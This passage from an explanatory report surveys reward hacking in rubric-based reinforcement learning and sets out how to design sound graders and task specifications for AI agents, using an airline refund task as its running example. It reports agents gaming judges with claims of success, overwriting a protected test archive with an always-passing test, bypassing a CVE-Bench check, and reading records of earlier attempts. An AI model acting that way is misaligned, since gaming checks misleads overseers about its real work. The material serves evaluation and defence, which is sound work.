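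Even the best judge of coding logs that Peng and colleagues tested got about a tenth of its verdicts wrong, so some errors will enter the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers.

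At regular points in training, the researchers measured the share of items newly accepted by the training judge that all three other judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts were wrong acceptances. That figure is a share of all verdicts, so it isn't directly comparable, but it didn't indicate that the problem would grow.

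The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They counted an item with several parts as met when the answer met only some of them, credited a claim the answer never stated, or accepted something that was only on the right topic.

Training with the weaker judge eventually lowered the model's HealthBench scores, which peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, scores rose until the end of training.

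Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. In science, the score Claude gave fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A difference in strictness alone would not explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

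Claims of success misled judges in Advani's study, and a model in training can also raise its score by making them. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded answers with an instruction not to reward claims of correctness by themselves, and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

### Conflicting items and cheap items

Even a perfect judge would not fix faults in the rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), a model wrote new rubric items during training for a task about detecting humour. It copied two existing items word for word but with the sign reversed. An answer that met one of these items gained a point from the original and lost it to the copy, so the pair could no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones. The program that removed useless items checked each one separately and could miss the conflict.

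Most conflicts are less obvious. An airline might ask its agent to be brief and also to mention every exception to the fare rule. If ten criteria cover the exceptions and only one covers brevity, training will produce long replies.

An ordinary weighted average also gives the same credit for an item however hard it is. If the model meets item i with probability pᵢ, its expected reward is Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ, so raising pᵢ by ten points adds the same reward for any item of the same weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a medical rubric that rewards a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to stay hydrated equally. The decision needs clinical reasoning that the model may lack, whereas the reminder is very easy to add. When the researchers altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a specific item without analysing it earned substantial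 credit.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. After training with the stronger judge, the model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but a slightly smaller share of the criteria for being correct or leaving something out.

The three independent judges preferred the trained model on 86% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. No people took part in this comparison, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that the rubric's imbalance caused the decline. The answers also contained more incorrect claims as training went on, so the judges weren't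 just objecting to their length.

### Code checks and judges for computer-use agents

Agents that operate office software produce spreadsheets, slides and memos, which code can only partly check. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares code and model judges as rewards for such agents. The paper comes from Scale AI, which makes training tasks and graders of this kind and so benefits if developers decide they need better ones. Gunjal and Mahmoud's studies also come from Scale.

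Coding models wrote 603 graders for the company, and all of them gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished work for 38 tasks, and none of the 38 graders failed the result. In 25 cases, the score stayed at 1.0 because the checks didn't cover the error. In the other 13, a check caught the error, but averaging it with the other checks meant the total fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. A model judge with the same items and weights could have had both faults.

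The judge had other weaknesses. It scored three identical copies of one output 0, 0.125 and 0.175, whereas code gave all three the same score. It also gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5, because the software that prepared the memo for it had left out the charts, yet it accepted the items about the missing charts. With the charts included, the memo scored 0.98. Judges are also slow, and training has to wait for them at each step.

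Shi and colleagues recommend using code to check counts and formats, a judge to assess taste and meaning, gates for the most important facts, and separate item scores to keep the reward dense. This advice fits their evidence, though they don't report training an agent with the combined grader.

A criterion can be adequate for ranking models and still be a bad training target. The Qwen Team compared judges for training models to build web pages. Its rubric judge, which looked at code and screenshots, ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when the team used static judges of this kind as a reward, models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. Training with a judge that clicked through the page in a browser gave better test results without the extra length.

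### Whether more criteria make gaming harder

The argument for adding criteria is that an agent then gains less by gaming any one of them. Gaming a grader's only check earns the full score, while gaming one of 20 equally weighted checks earns 5% of it.

But the same dilution applies to honest work. Suppose the airline has four equally weighted items for a refund request and adds 16 more on greeting, tone and layout. The correct decision falls from 25% of the score to 5%, and an agent that meets only the new items scores 80%. Long lists can also reward the same thing repeatedly. Shi and colleagues describe a task whose rubric gave credit for the same figures in a spreadsheet, again in a report and again in the slides.

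Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving agents more visible tests, including some that combined several features. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9 for a database program, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed for several other programs. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that is capable but lacked feedback, and can make things worse when the requirements are too hard to satisfy together.

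How the items are combined seems to matter more than how many there are. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped the same items and gave credit only when a whole group was met, which stopped answers from earning credit for merely naming things. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the essential items as gates. This may make rewards rare again, because an agent that always fails an essential item always scores zero.

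Yang and colleagues kept the items but hid a random half of them at each training step, so that no trick would work every time. Averaged over the last third of training, Claude's score was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. The decline slowed but didn't stop. Hiding 60% of the items gave slightly worse results than hiding none, probably because too few remained to cover the task.

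Changing the weights is less promising. A method that gave more weight to items on which the model's answers differed most scored 27.0% in medicine, below ordinary training. *Focal Reward* (2026) reports that giving extra weight to rarely met items produced the largest gains on those items. But it measured those gains by the items' own scores, and in the other studies that kind of improvement misled the training judge.

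### Held-out criteria

A held-out criterion is one the developer never uses to train an agent or choose between versions, such as SpecBench's hidden tests. The visible tests for a database check each feature separately, while the hidden ones combine features in a single query, as a real user would. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the written description, and a reference solution passes both sets. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

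Across 30 programs, nearly all agents did well on the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but deliberate exploits were rare. Agents more often built features that worked separately but failed when combined, so a gap doesn't show that an agent cheated. This may help explain the disagreement Rogero reports about whether more capable models hack more. SpecBench found smaller gaps for stronger models, as one would expect if the gap partly measures the ability to build a working system. Cursor looked for retrieved solutions instead and generally found more hacking by stronger models.

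A held-out criterion can also show when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, the training score kept rising to the end, but the independent judges' score peaked around the middle. A developer who saw only the training score would have kept a worse model.

A small gap is weaker evidence than a large one, because the held-out criterion may have the same blind spot as the training criterion. HealthBench scores rose throughout Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training with the stronger judge, even though judges without a rubric rated the answers as worse than before. Like the training rubric, HealthBench gives most of its weight (about 76%) to whether an answer includes certain things. It therefore missed the decline, which a different kind of criterion revealed.

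Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer compares twenty versions of an agent on the same held-out tests and keeps the highest scorer, its score is probably too high, because the choice favours versions that happened to suit those tests. The developer then needs new tests to find out how good the chosen version is.

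## How to specify a task and its edge cases

Developers who keep changing an agent will keep needing new tests, which can easily repeat the faults of the old ones. Official guidance offers limited help, as NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international group of AI institutes, covers neither agent evaluation nor how to build an evaluation. More detailed advice comes from Anthropic's engineering guide, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and paid and volunteer reviewers of benchmark tasks. Their advice can be arranged as steps that each catch a particular kind of error.

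### Start with the decision

An airline might use an agent to answer refund requests on its own, or to draft replies for an employee to check. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work unsupervised. The airline should therefore write down which use it intends before writing any criteria. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also puts the evaluation's objectives first. An evaluator who skips this step can judge every result correctly and still not learn whether the agent is good enough for its intended use.

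The decision also determines how much a fault matters. An employee who reads every reply can correct a false promise of a refund in a minute, but if nobody reads the replies, the customer will rely on that promise.

Anthropic describes how the video-editing company Descript built its evaluation around three demands: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". A run should fail if the agent breaks something, and the outcome to check is whether the agent did what the user asked. How well it did so is a matter of degree, which the evaluator can report separately.

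Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. The set should cover cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. When Anthropic tested web search in its own assistant, it included questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If an airline tested only refund requests for non-refundable tickets, an agent that refuses every refund would get full marks.

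### Match the instructions to the grader

Anthropic's test of a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. An evaluator can easily try this by giving two experts the instructions and a few finished runs, then having each judge the runs without seeing the other's verdicts. Where the verdicts differ, the task is probably ambiguous. The experts should also be able to do the task themselves.

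Perfect agreement is unlikely. The two human audits of τ-bench's airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues compared disagreed about nine of the 50.

Benchmark designers can reject some vague tasks even earlier, at the proposal stage. *CraftBench-UE* (2026), a benchmark for the game-building software Unreal Engine, accepts a proposed task only if explicit checks can verify the requested result, someone can observe that result without looking at a solution, and the agent can deliver it in a form stated in advance.

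The next step is to go through the grader line by line and note, for each check, the sentence in the instructions or the fact in the agent's surroundings from which the agent can learn about it. A check with no such source will cause false failures, so the evaluator should either tell the agent about it or delete it. In *ShellBench* (2026), for example, 87 criteria check that the agent's answer names the files it used, and in each case the request includes this requirement.

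A task description doesn't have to state every requirement. OpenAI counts a missing requirement as a fault only if the agent could not reasonably have inferred it. Its investigating agents studied the surrounding code before deciding, because that code often shows how a project names or arranges things.

Recommendations differ on how much detail task instructions should include. Drawing on experience reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) argues in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* for short instructions that describe only the desired result, because every extra word can add ambiguity or a detail that the tests don't cover. Bercovich concedes that most of the benchmark's reviewers probably hold a milder view. NIST recommends stating clear rules in the instructions to prevent cheating, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends specifying tool versions and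 answer formats.

These positions are compatible if the instructions state the required result and any prohibited actions but leave the steps to the agent. Deciding whether to require a particular format is harder. Bercovich objects to tasks that an agent fails only because it typed a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number. If another program has to read the field, that failure matters, and the instructions should specify the format. Otherwise, the grader should accept both versions.

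### Try out the grader before the agent

A reference solution must pass the grader. If it doesn't, the task is impossible or the grader rejects correct work. Bercovich adds that the solution must discover what it needs to know as an agent would. Someone who writes a task about correcting misspelled invoices knows which misspellings are in the data and can write a solution that fixes exactly those. That solution will pass even though an agent had no way of knowing which kinds to expect. In the refund task, the reference run should look up the ticket before declining and rely only on rules in the agent's policy.

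An agent that does nothing must fail the task. Terminal-Bench requires a check for this along with the reference solution, and *Task Criteria*, Abundant AI's guide for task reviewers, says that tests which pass without a solution aren't valid. This check would have exposed the problem with the one-line refund criterion within minutes.

Deliberately wrong solutions must fail too, because checks that fail an agent that does nothing can still pass one that does the wrong thing. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of 110 programming tasks for networked games, made and graded broken copies of its reference solutions to see which faults the tests would catch. For the refund task, the evaluator could write one run that promises a refund, one that pays it and takes it back, and one that recites every fare rule without answering. Each should fail for the intended reason, not because of an unrelated mistake.

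Bercovich also recommends asking an agent to pass a task without doing the work. An audit of five public benchmarks for command-line agents found that agents could do this in over 15% of tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe how an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of them. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could overwrite it without the password and substitute a test that always passes.

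Finally, the tests must accept different correct solutions. In one task that Bercovich reviewed, the agent had to set file permissions so that only certain people could carry out certain operations. One group of tests tried the operations as different users. Another compared the permission settings with expected values, so it might have rejected different settings that had the same effect.

Testing graders on handmade examples can't replace checking them on real runs. *Back to Basics* (2026) graded web agents with both code and a model judge. On 549 human demonstrations and near misses, the code was right 98.9% of the time and the judge 98.2%. A person then reviewed 120 agent runs, deliberately chosen to include many on which the graders disagreed. In 60 of these runs, only one grader had accepted the work, and the person accepted it in 53 of those 60. In most disagreements, therefore, the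 grader that rejected the work was wrong. The researchers later corrected more of the code checks and removed seven tasks.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Many of these checks appear in the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, which UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* sets out as 43 questions. Only some apply to any one task, because the relevant grading questions depend on the kind of result the agent produces.

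| Subject | Questions | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Task and surroundings | 10 | Stated tool versions, services that stay available, a rule for when they fail, a clean start for every run, no access to the answers, an environment that doesn't change, a verified answer key, proof that the task is solvable, an automatic reference solver, no exploitable flaws |
| Text answers | 5 | Acceptance of equivalent wording and extra words, correct handling of "not", no credit for listing every answer or guessing |
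| Model judges | 2 | Evidence of accuracy and consistency, resistance to manipulation |
| Program tests | 7 | Verified tests, a measure of their quality, edge cases, varied inputs that affect the output, coverage of the whole program, stable results |
| Final states | 3 | Every acceptable state, checks for unwanted changes elsewhere, a state too complex to reach by accident |
| Multistep reasoning | 3 | A stated answer format, little chance of guessing correctly, quality scores that resist gaming |
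| Reporting | 13 | Open data and code, protection against memorised answers, a clear statement of what the benchmark measures, known flaws and their effects, statistical uncertainty, results for people and for trivial agents |

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven, faulty grading in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten.

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on websites. Its check for the SLEEP command, described earlier, failed the checklist's question about final states. Trial runs revealed a second fault when agents passed one type of attack every time. Agents were supposed to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server, but the grader recorded only whether anything had contacted it. Agents could contact it directly because they were on the same network. Blocking this route lowered their success rates by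 10%. Together, the repairs reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points, and the SLEEP check alone could account for nearly all of that. The two effects probably overlap, since an agent needs only one successful attack to pass.

This strong result comes from a single benchmark with unusually complicated grading, so other benchmarks may gain less. Routine details of the environment can matter just as much. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section broke because live websites had changed, and a leading agent's score in that section was 28 points too low. Data left over from earlier runs can instead inflate scores. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the records of previous attempts.

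### Read logs with a question in mind

Trial solutions reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Logs of real runs can reveal others, and some results suggest which logs to read first. Anthropic says that a task no frontier model passes in many attempts is most often broken. However, zero passes in 100 runs are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so this result justifies reading the logs but not deleting the task. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for agents that fail easy tasks or succeed only on hard ones.

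Bercovich runs new tasks in batches of five and looks for what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 kept opening a text editor it couldn't operate and got stuck. This was a failure by the agent, not a flaw in the task.

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for turning such reading into a measurement. Suppose the airline suspects that its agent promises refunds it never pays. The airline should first decide what the analysis has to establish. If it wants to find a rare and harmful act, its search should flag even doubtful cases, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms but will never see the cases the search missed. If it wants to estimate how often something happens, it has to keep both false alarms and missed cases low.

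It should then confirm that the logs include the policy, the tool results and the agent's messages, since recognising a false promise requires all three. After that, it needs a written procedure for labelling runs, which it refines on some logs and checks against human labels on others.

The last principle is to relate the labels to the results. If false promises occur only in runs that failed anyway, they don't inflate the pass rate. The airline can also compare the success rate of runs in which the agent reads the fare rule with that of the other runs. If the rates are 80% and 40%, the agent succeeds twice as often when it reads the rule. This doesn't prove that reading the rule helps, because the agent may skip the rule on harder requests.

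### Freeze the criterion and number its versions

When evaluators fix faults in a criterion while watching particular agents, the changes can favour those agents. GameEngineBench therefore froze its tests, had every agent solve all the tasks again, and graded only the new solutions.

Later changes to a task need a version number. Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations maintained by the UK's AI Security Institute, publishes a version number, a list of changes and the settings for its copy of τ²-bench. GPT-5 scored 58.0% on the airline tasks there, with no limit on messages, and 62.5% on the public leaderboard, where the limit was 100. The standard error is 7.1 points, so the gap may be due to chance, but readers couldn't compare the scores without knowing the settings.

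Old versions remain useful for comparison with earlier results. Princeton University publishes τ-bench results for all 50 original airline tasks. A second page, Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, covers only the sound tasks and gives the reasons for excluding the rest.

Standards can also change when nothing was wrong with them. Several companies that supplied tasks for *AlphaEval* (2026) raised their standards during the evaluation because agents had improved. Without a new version number, the agents would have seemed to get worse.

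Storing a verdict for each requirement makes such changes easier. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, the model judge is not given the severity of each requirement. A program applies the severities afterwards, so the researchers can change the scoring rule without grading the runs again.

### Rules for edge cases

Some situations recur in almost every evaluation, and it's better to decide how to handle them before the first run than to argue about them once a score depends on the answer.

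| Edge case | Defensible rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible request | Require the agent to tell the user that it can't be done, and add a similar request that is possible | Twice as many tasks, and a judge to read the answer |
| Several acceptable results | List the conditions that every acceptable result meets | A forgotten condition lets bad results pass |
| Clarifying question | Let the simulated user answer, and grade the run at its end | Longer runs, and more chances for the simulated user to make a mistake |
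| Refusal of a legitimate task | Count it as a failure when measuring usefulness, and report refusals separately | Someone has to distinguish refusing from giving up |
| Timeout | Grade the work as it stands when the announced time runs out | Slow but capable agents score lower |
| Broken tool | Repeat the run under a fixed rule if the evaluator's equipment failed | Someone has to establish whose fault it was |
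| Correct state, false statement to the user | Fail the run if the user could act on the statement | A judge or a person has to read every conversation |
| Harm later undone | Fail the run if the act could have cost someone something in the meantime | Some harmless slips that the agent corrected will fail |
| Numerical answer | Accept any value precise enough for the user's purpose, and always allow for rounding | A range that is too wide rewards guessing |

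*EverydayBench* (2026) shows how to handle tasks with several acceptable results. When a user asks for flats to rent, the grader checks the answer against a set of conditions instead of a fixed list of correct flats. These conditions include that the agent calculated each monthly cost correctly, that the cost is within the user's limit, and that the landlord's own page supports the quoted rent. Each request has 7.6 conditions on average. If a page can't be opened, the grader records the claim as unverified instead of wrong.

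Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on what the score will be used to decide. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had underestimated models' hacking ability because some models refused the task and others quietly stopped working on it. Both can rightly count as failures for a company that needs the work done, but not for someone who wants to know what a model could do if misused.

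GameEngineBench reran runs that failed because of equipment faults or usage limits, but graded runs that timed out on whatever they had produced by then. Bercovich accepts time limits but warns that short ones hide information, and would like graded scores that show how results improve with more time. Telling agents how many minutes they had left didn't help, because they began to act irrationally near the end.

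A tolerance can be hard to justify even when good runs always fall within it. Bercovich trained a language model 25 times and tested it with a puzzle about word meanings. The expected word was always among the top 75 answers, but its rank varied from 1 to 40. A tolerance of 75 would accept all 25 models but might also accept a poor one. An evaluator should test a proposed tolerance on bad results as well as good ones.

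### The refund task rewritten

The one-line criterion for the refund task was that the booking record must be the same at the end as at the start. A full specification might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Can the agent answer refund requests without an employee checking its replies? |
| Request | A customer with a non-refundable ticket asks for a refund, and asks again after a refusal. The simulated customer doesn't leave while the agent still has something to do. |
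| Policy given to the agent | Non-refundable tickets earn no refund, credit or voucher, even after an upgrade. Verify customers before discussing or changing their bookings. Tell them only what the policy and the records support. |
| Outcome check | The ticket is still valid, with the same flight, passenger and fare type. The agent has told the customer, in any wording, that the airline won't refund it. |
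| Gate: money | The agent never issues a refund, credit or voucher for the ticket, even if it later takes it back. |
| Gate: identity | The agent never reveals or changes booking details before verifying the customer. |
| Gate: truth | The agent never makes a false statement about the money, the ticket or the rules that the customer could act on. |
| Reported separately | Whether the agent gave the reason, its tone, the number of messages, needless lookups, transfers to staff |
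| Unforeseen solution | If a run passes the gates and answers the customer, but changes the booking in a way the policy doesn't address, the grader marks it as undecided and people review it. |

The words "even after an upgrade" close the loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in a similar task. They belong in the policy, where the agent can read them, not only in the grader. The set also needs companion tasks, such as one where the agent should refund a refundable ticket and one where the caller fails the identity check.

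The specification has only three gates because every gate adds false failures. Two of them cover actions that are hard to undo once a real customer is involved. The money gate, for example, is there because a customer may spend a refund before the agent takes it back. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker support for focusing on actions that change something. On τ-bench's airline tasks, each additional deviation in such an action was associated with up to 92% lower odds of success, but τ-bench grades the final database, so wrong changes to it are almost certain to cause failure.

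Code can apply the gates for money and identity, but a person or a model has to read the answer to apply the truth gate. Bercovich reports that the third version of Terminal-Bench allows model judges only in rare cases, and only if the task's author shows that the judge practically never errs, for example because several different models always agree. Anthropic is more permissive. It recommends code where possible and model judges where necessary, provided that the judges can answer "Unknown" and someone checks them against experts.

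The difference probably comes from the tasks each covers. Terminal-Bench can exclude tasks that code can't grade, but an airline can't limit its agent to statements that code can grade. For the airline, having a judge flag doubtful statements and a person confirm them is better than having no check. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can make the same mistake.

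Here are four runs graded under both versions.

| What the agent does | One-line criterion | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies the customer, declines and explains, while opening the record updates its "last opened" time | Fail | Pass |
| Sends no message and calls no tool | Pass | Fail, because the customer got no answer |
| Verifies the customer and declines, then says after more pressure that a refund is on its way | Pass | Fail at the truth gate |
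| Verifies the customer, declines, and at her request puts the ticket in her sister's name | Fail | Undecided |

The one-line criterion gets the first three runs wrong, though it does reject an agent that simply pays the refund. In the fourth run, the agent protected the airline's money and told the truth, and the customer's ticket won't go to waste. But the airline may not want people to pass tickets on, and its policy doesn't cover this.

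Two people who don't know which agent produced the run should compare it with the written policy. If they can't agree, the airline has to decide. If it allows name changes, the evaluator updates the outcome check to accept them and regrades the stored runs of every agent. If it forbids them, the new rule goes into the policy for future runs, and the old run stays out of the score because the agent couldn't have known the rule. Until the airline decides, the evaluator can report a range. With 90 passes, 6 failures and 4 undecided runs out of 100, the success rate is between 90% and 94%.

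### Situations nobody foresaw

Kirgis and colleagues agree that no specification can cover everything agents will do, and they use this to argue that better benchmarks would not make log analysis unnecessary. As tasks grow longer, even the most careful evaluator will miss some shortcuts.

The refund specification has a gap. An agent could decline the refund, advise the customer to invent an illness so that another department will pay, and still pass the outcome check and all three gates. Only someone who read the log would notice. The evaluator could then add a gate against helping customers deceive the airline.

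The objection is a good reason not to list every acceptable route, but it isn't a reason to prefer the one-line criterion, which accounts for even fewer cases. A specification can be incomplete and still useful if it includes a way to handle unexpected cases.

An evaluator who rules on unexpected solutions after seeing the scores can accept one agent's odd solution and reject another's that is no worse. Hiding the agents' names, applying each ruling to every agent and publishing the number of undecided runs make this kind of favoritism harder.

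The specification could also grow with every incident until nobody can follow it, so Bercovich's warning about extra words applies. Before adding a clause, the evaluator can ask whether the airline would include it in the instructions for a new employee. If it wouldn't, the case may be too unusual for the evaluation, and the evaluator can drop the task instead.

### What the review costs

This checking takes time, mostly from people who know the subject. The AlphaEval team needed three to four rounds of revision for each company. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro took 1,430 reviews by engineers, five for each task that an automatic filter marked as suspicious. Without the filter, the audit would have taken 3,655 reviews, but the engineers did not examine any faults the filter missed.

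Models can help find faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues had two models review runs of τ-bench's airline tasks in five steps. For each run, the models checked whether it had failed, whether the agent had followed the policy, whether the agent had done what the customer asked, and whether an error in the task explained the failure, then assigned a final label. Each model missed only one or two of the faulty tasks, but people still had to rule out the false alarms.

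Reading logs takes less compute than making new runs because a judge reads a finished run only a few times, whereas an agent processes its growing record at every step. Kirgis and colleagues believe that reading a few logs closely is also more useful than making more runs. This is plausible when nobody has read any logs yet, since more runs won't expose a faulty criterion. Once the criterion is sound, additional runs may help more.

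How many logs to read depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault affects a share q of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen logs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Someone who reads 30 logs has a 96% chance of seeing a fault that affects one run in ten, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that affects one run in a hundred. An airline worried about a rare but expensive mistake should therefore have code or a model search every log and have people read the flagged logs. For a quick comparison of two prompts, 30 logs may be enough.
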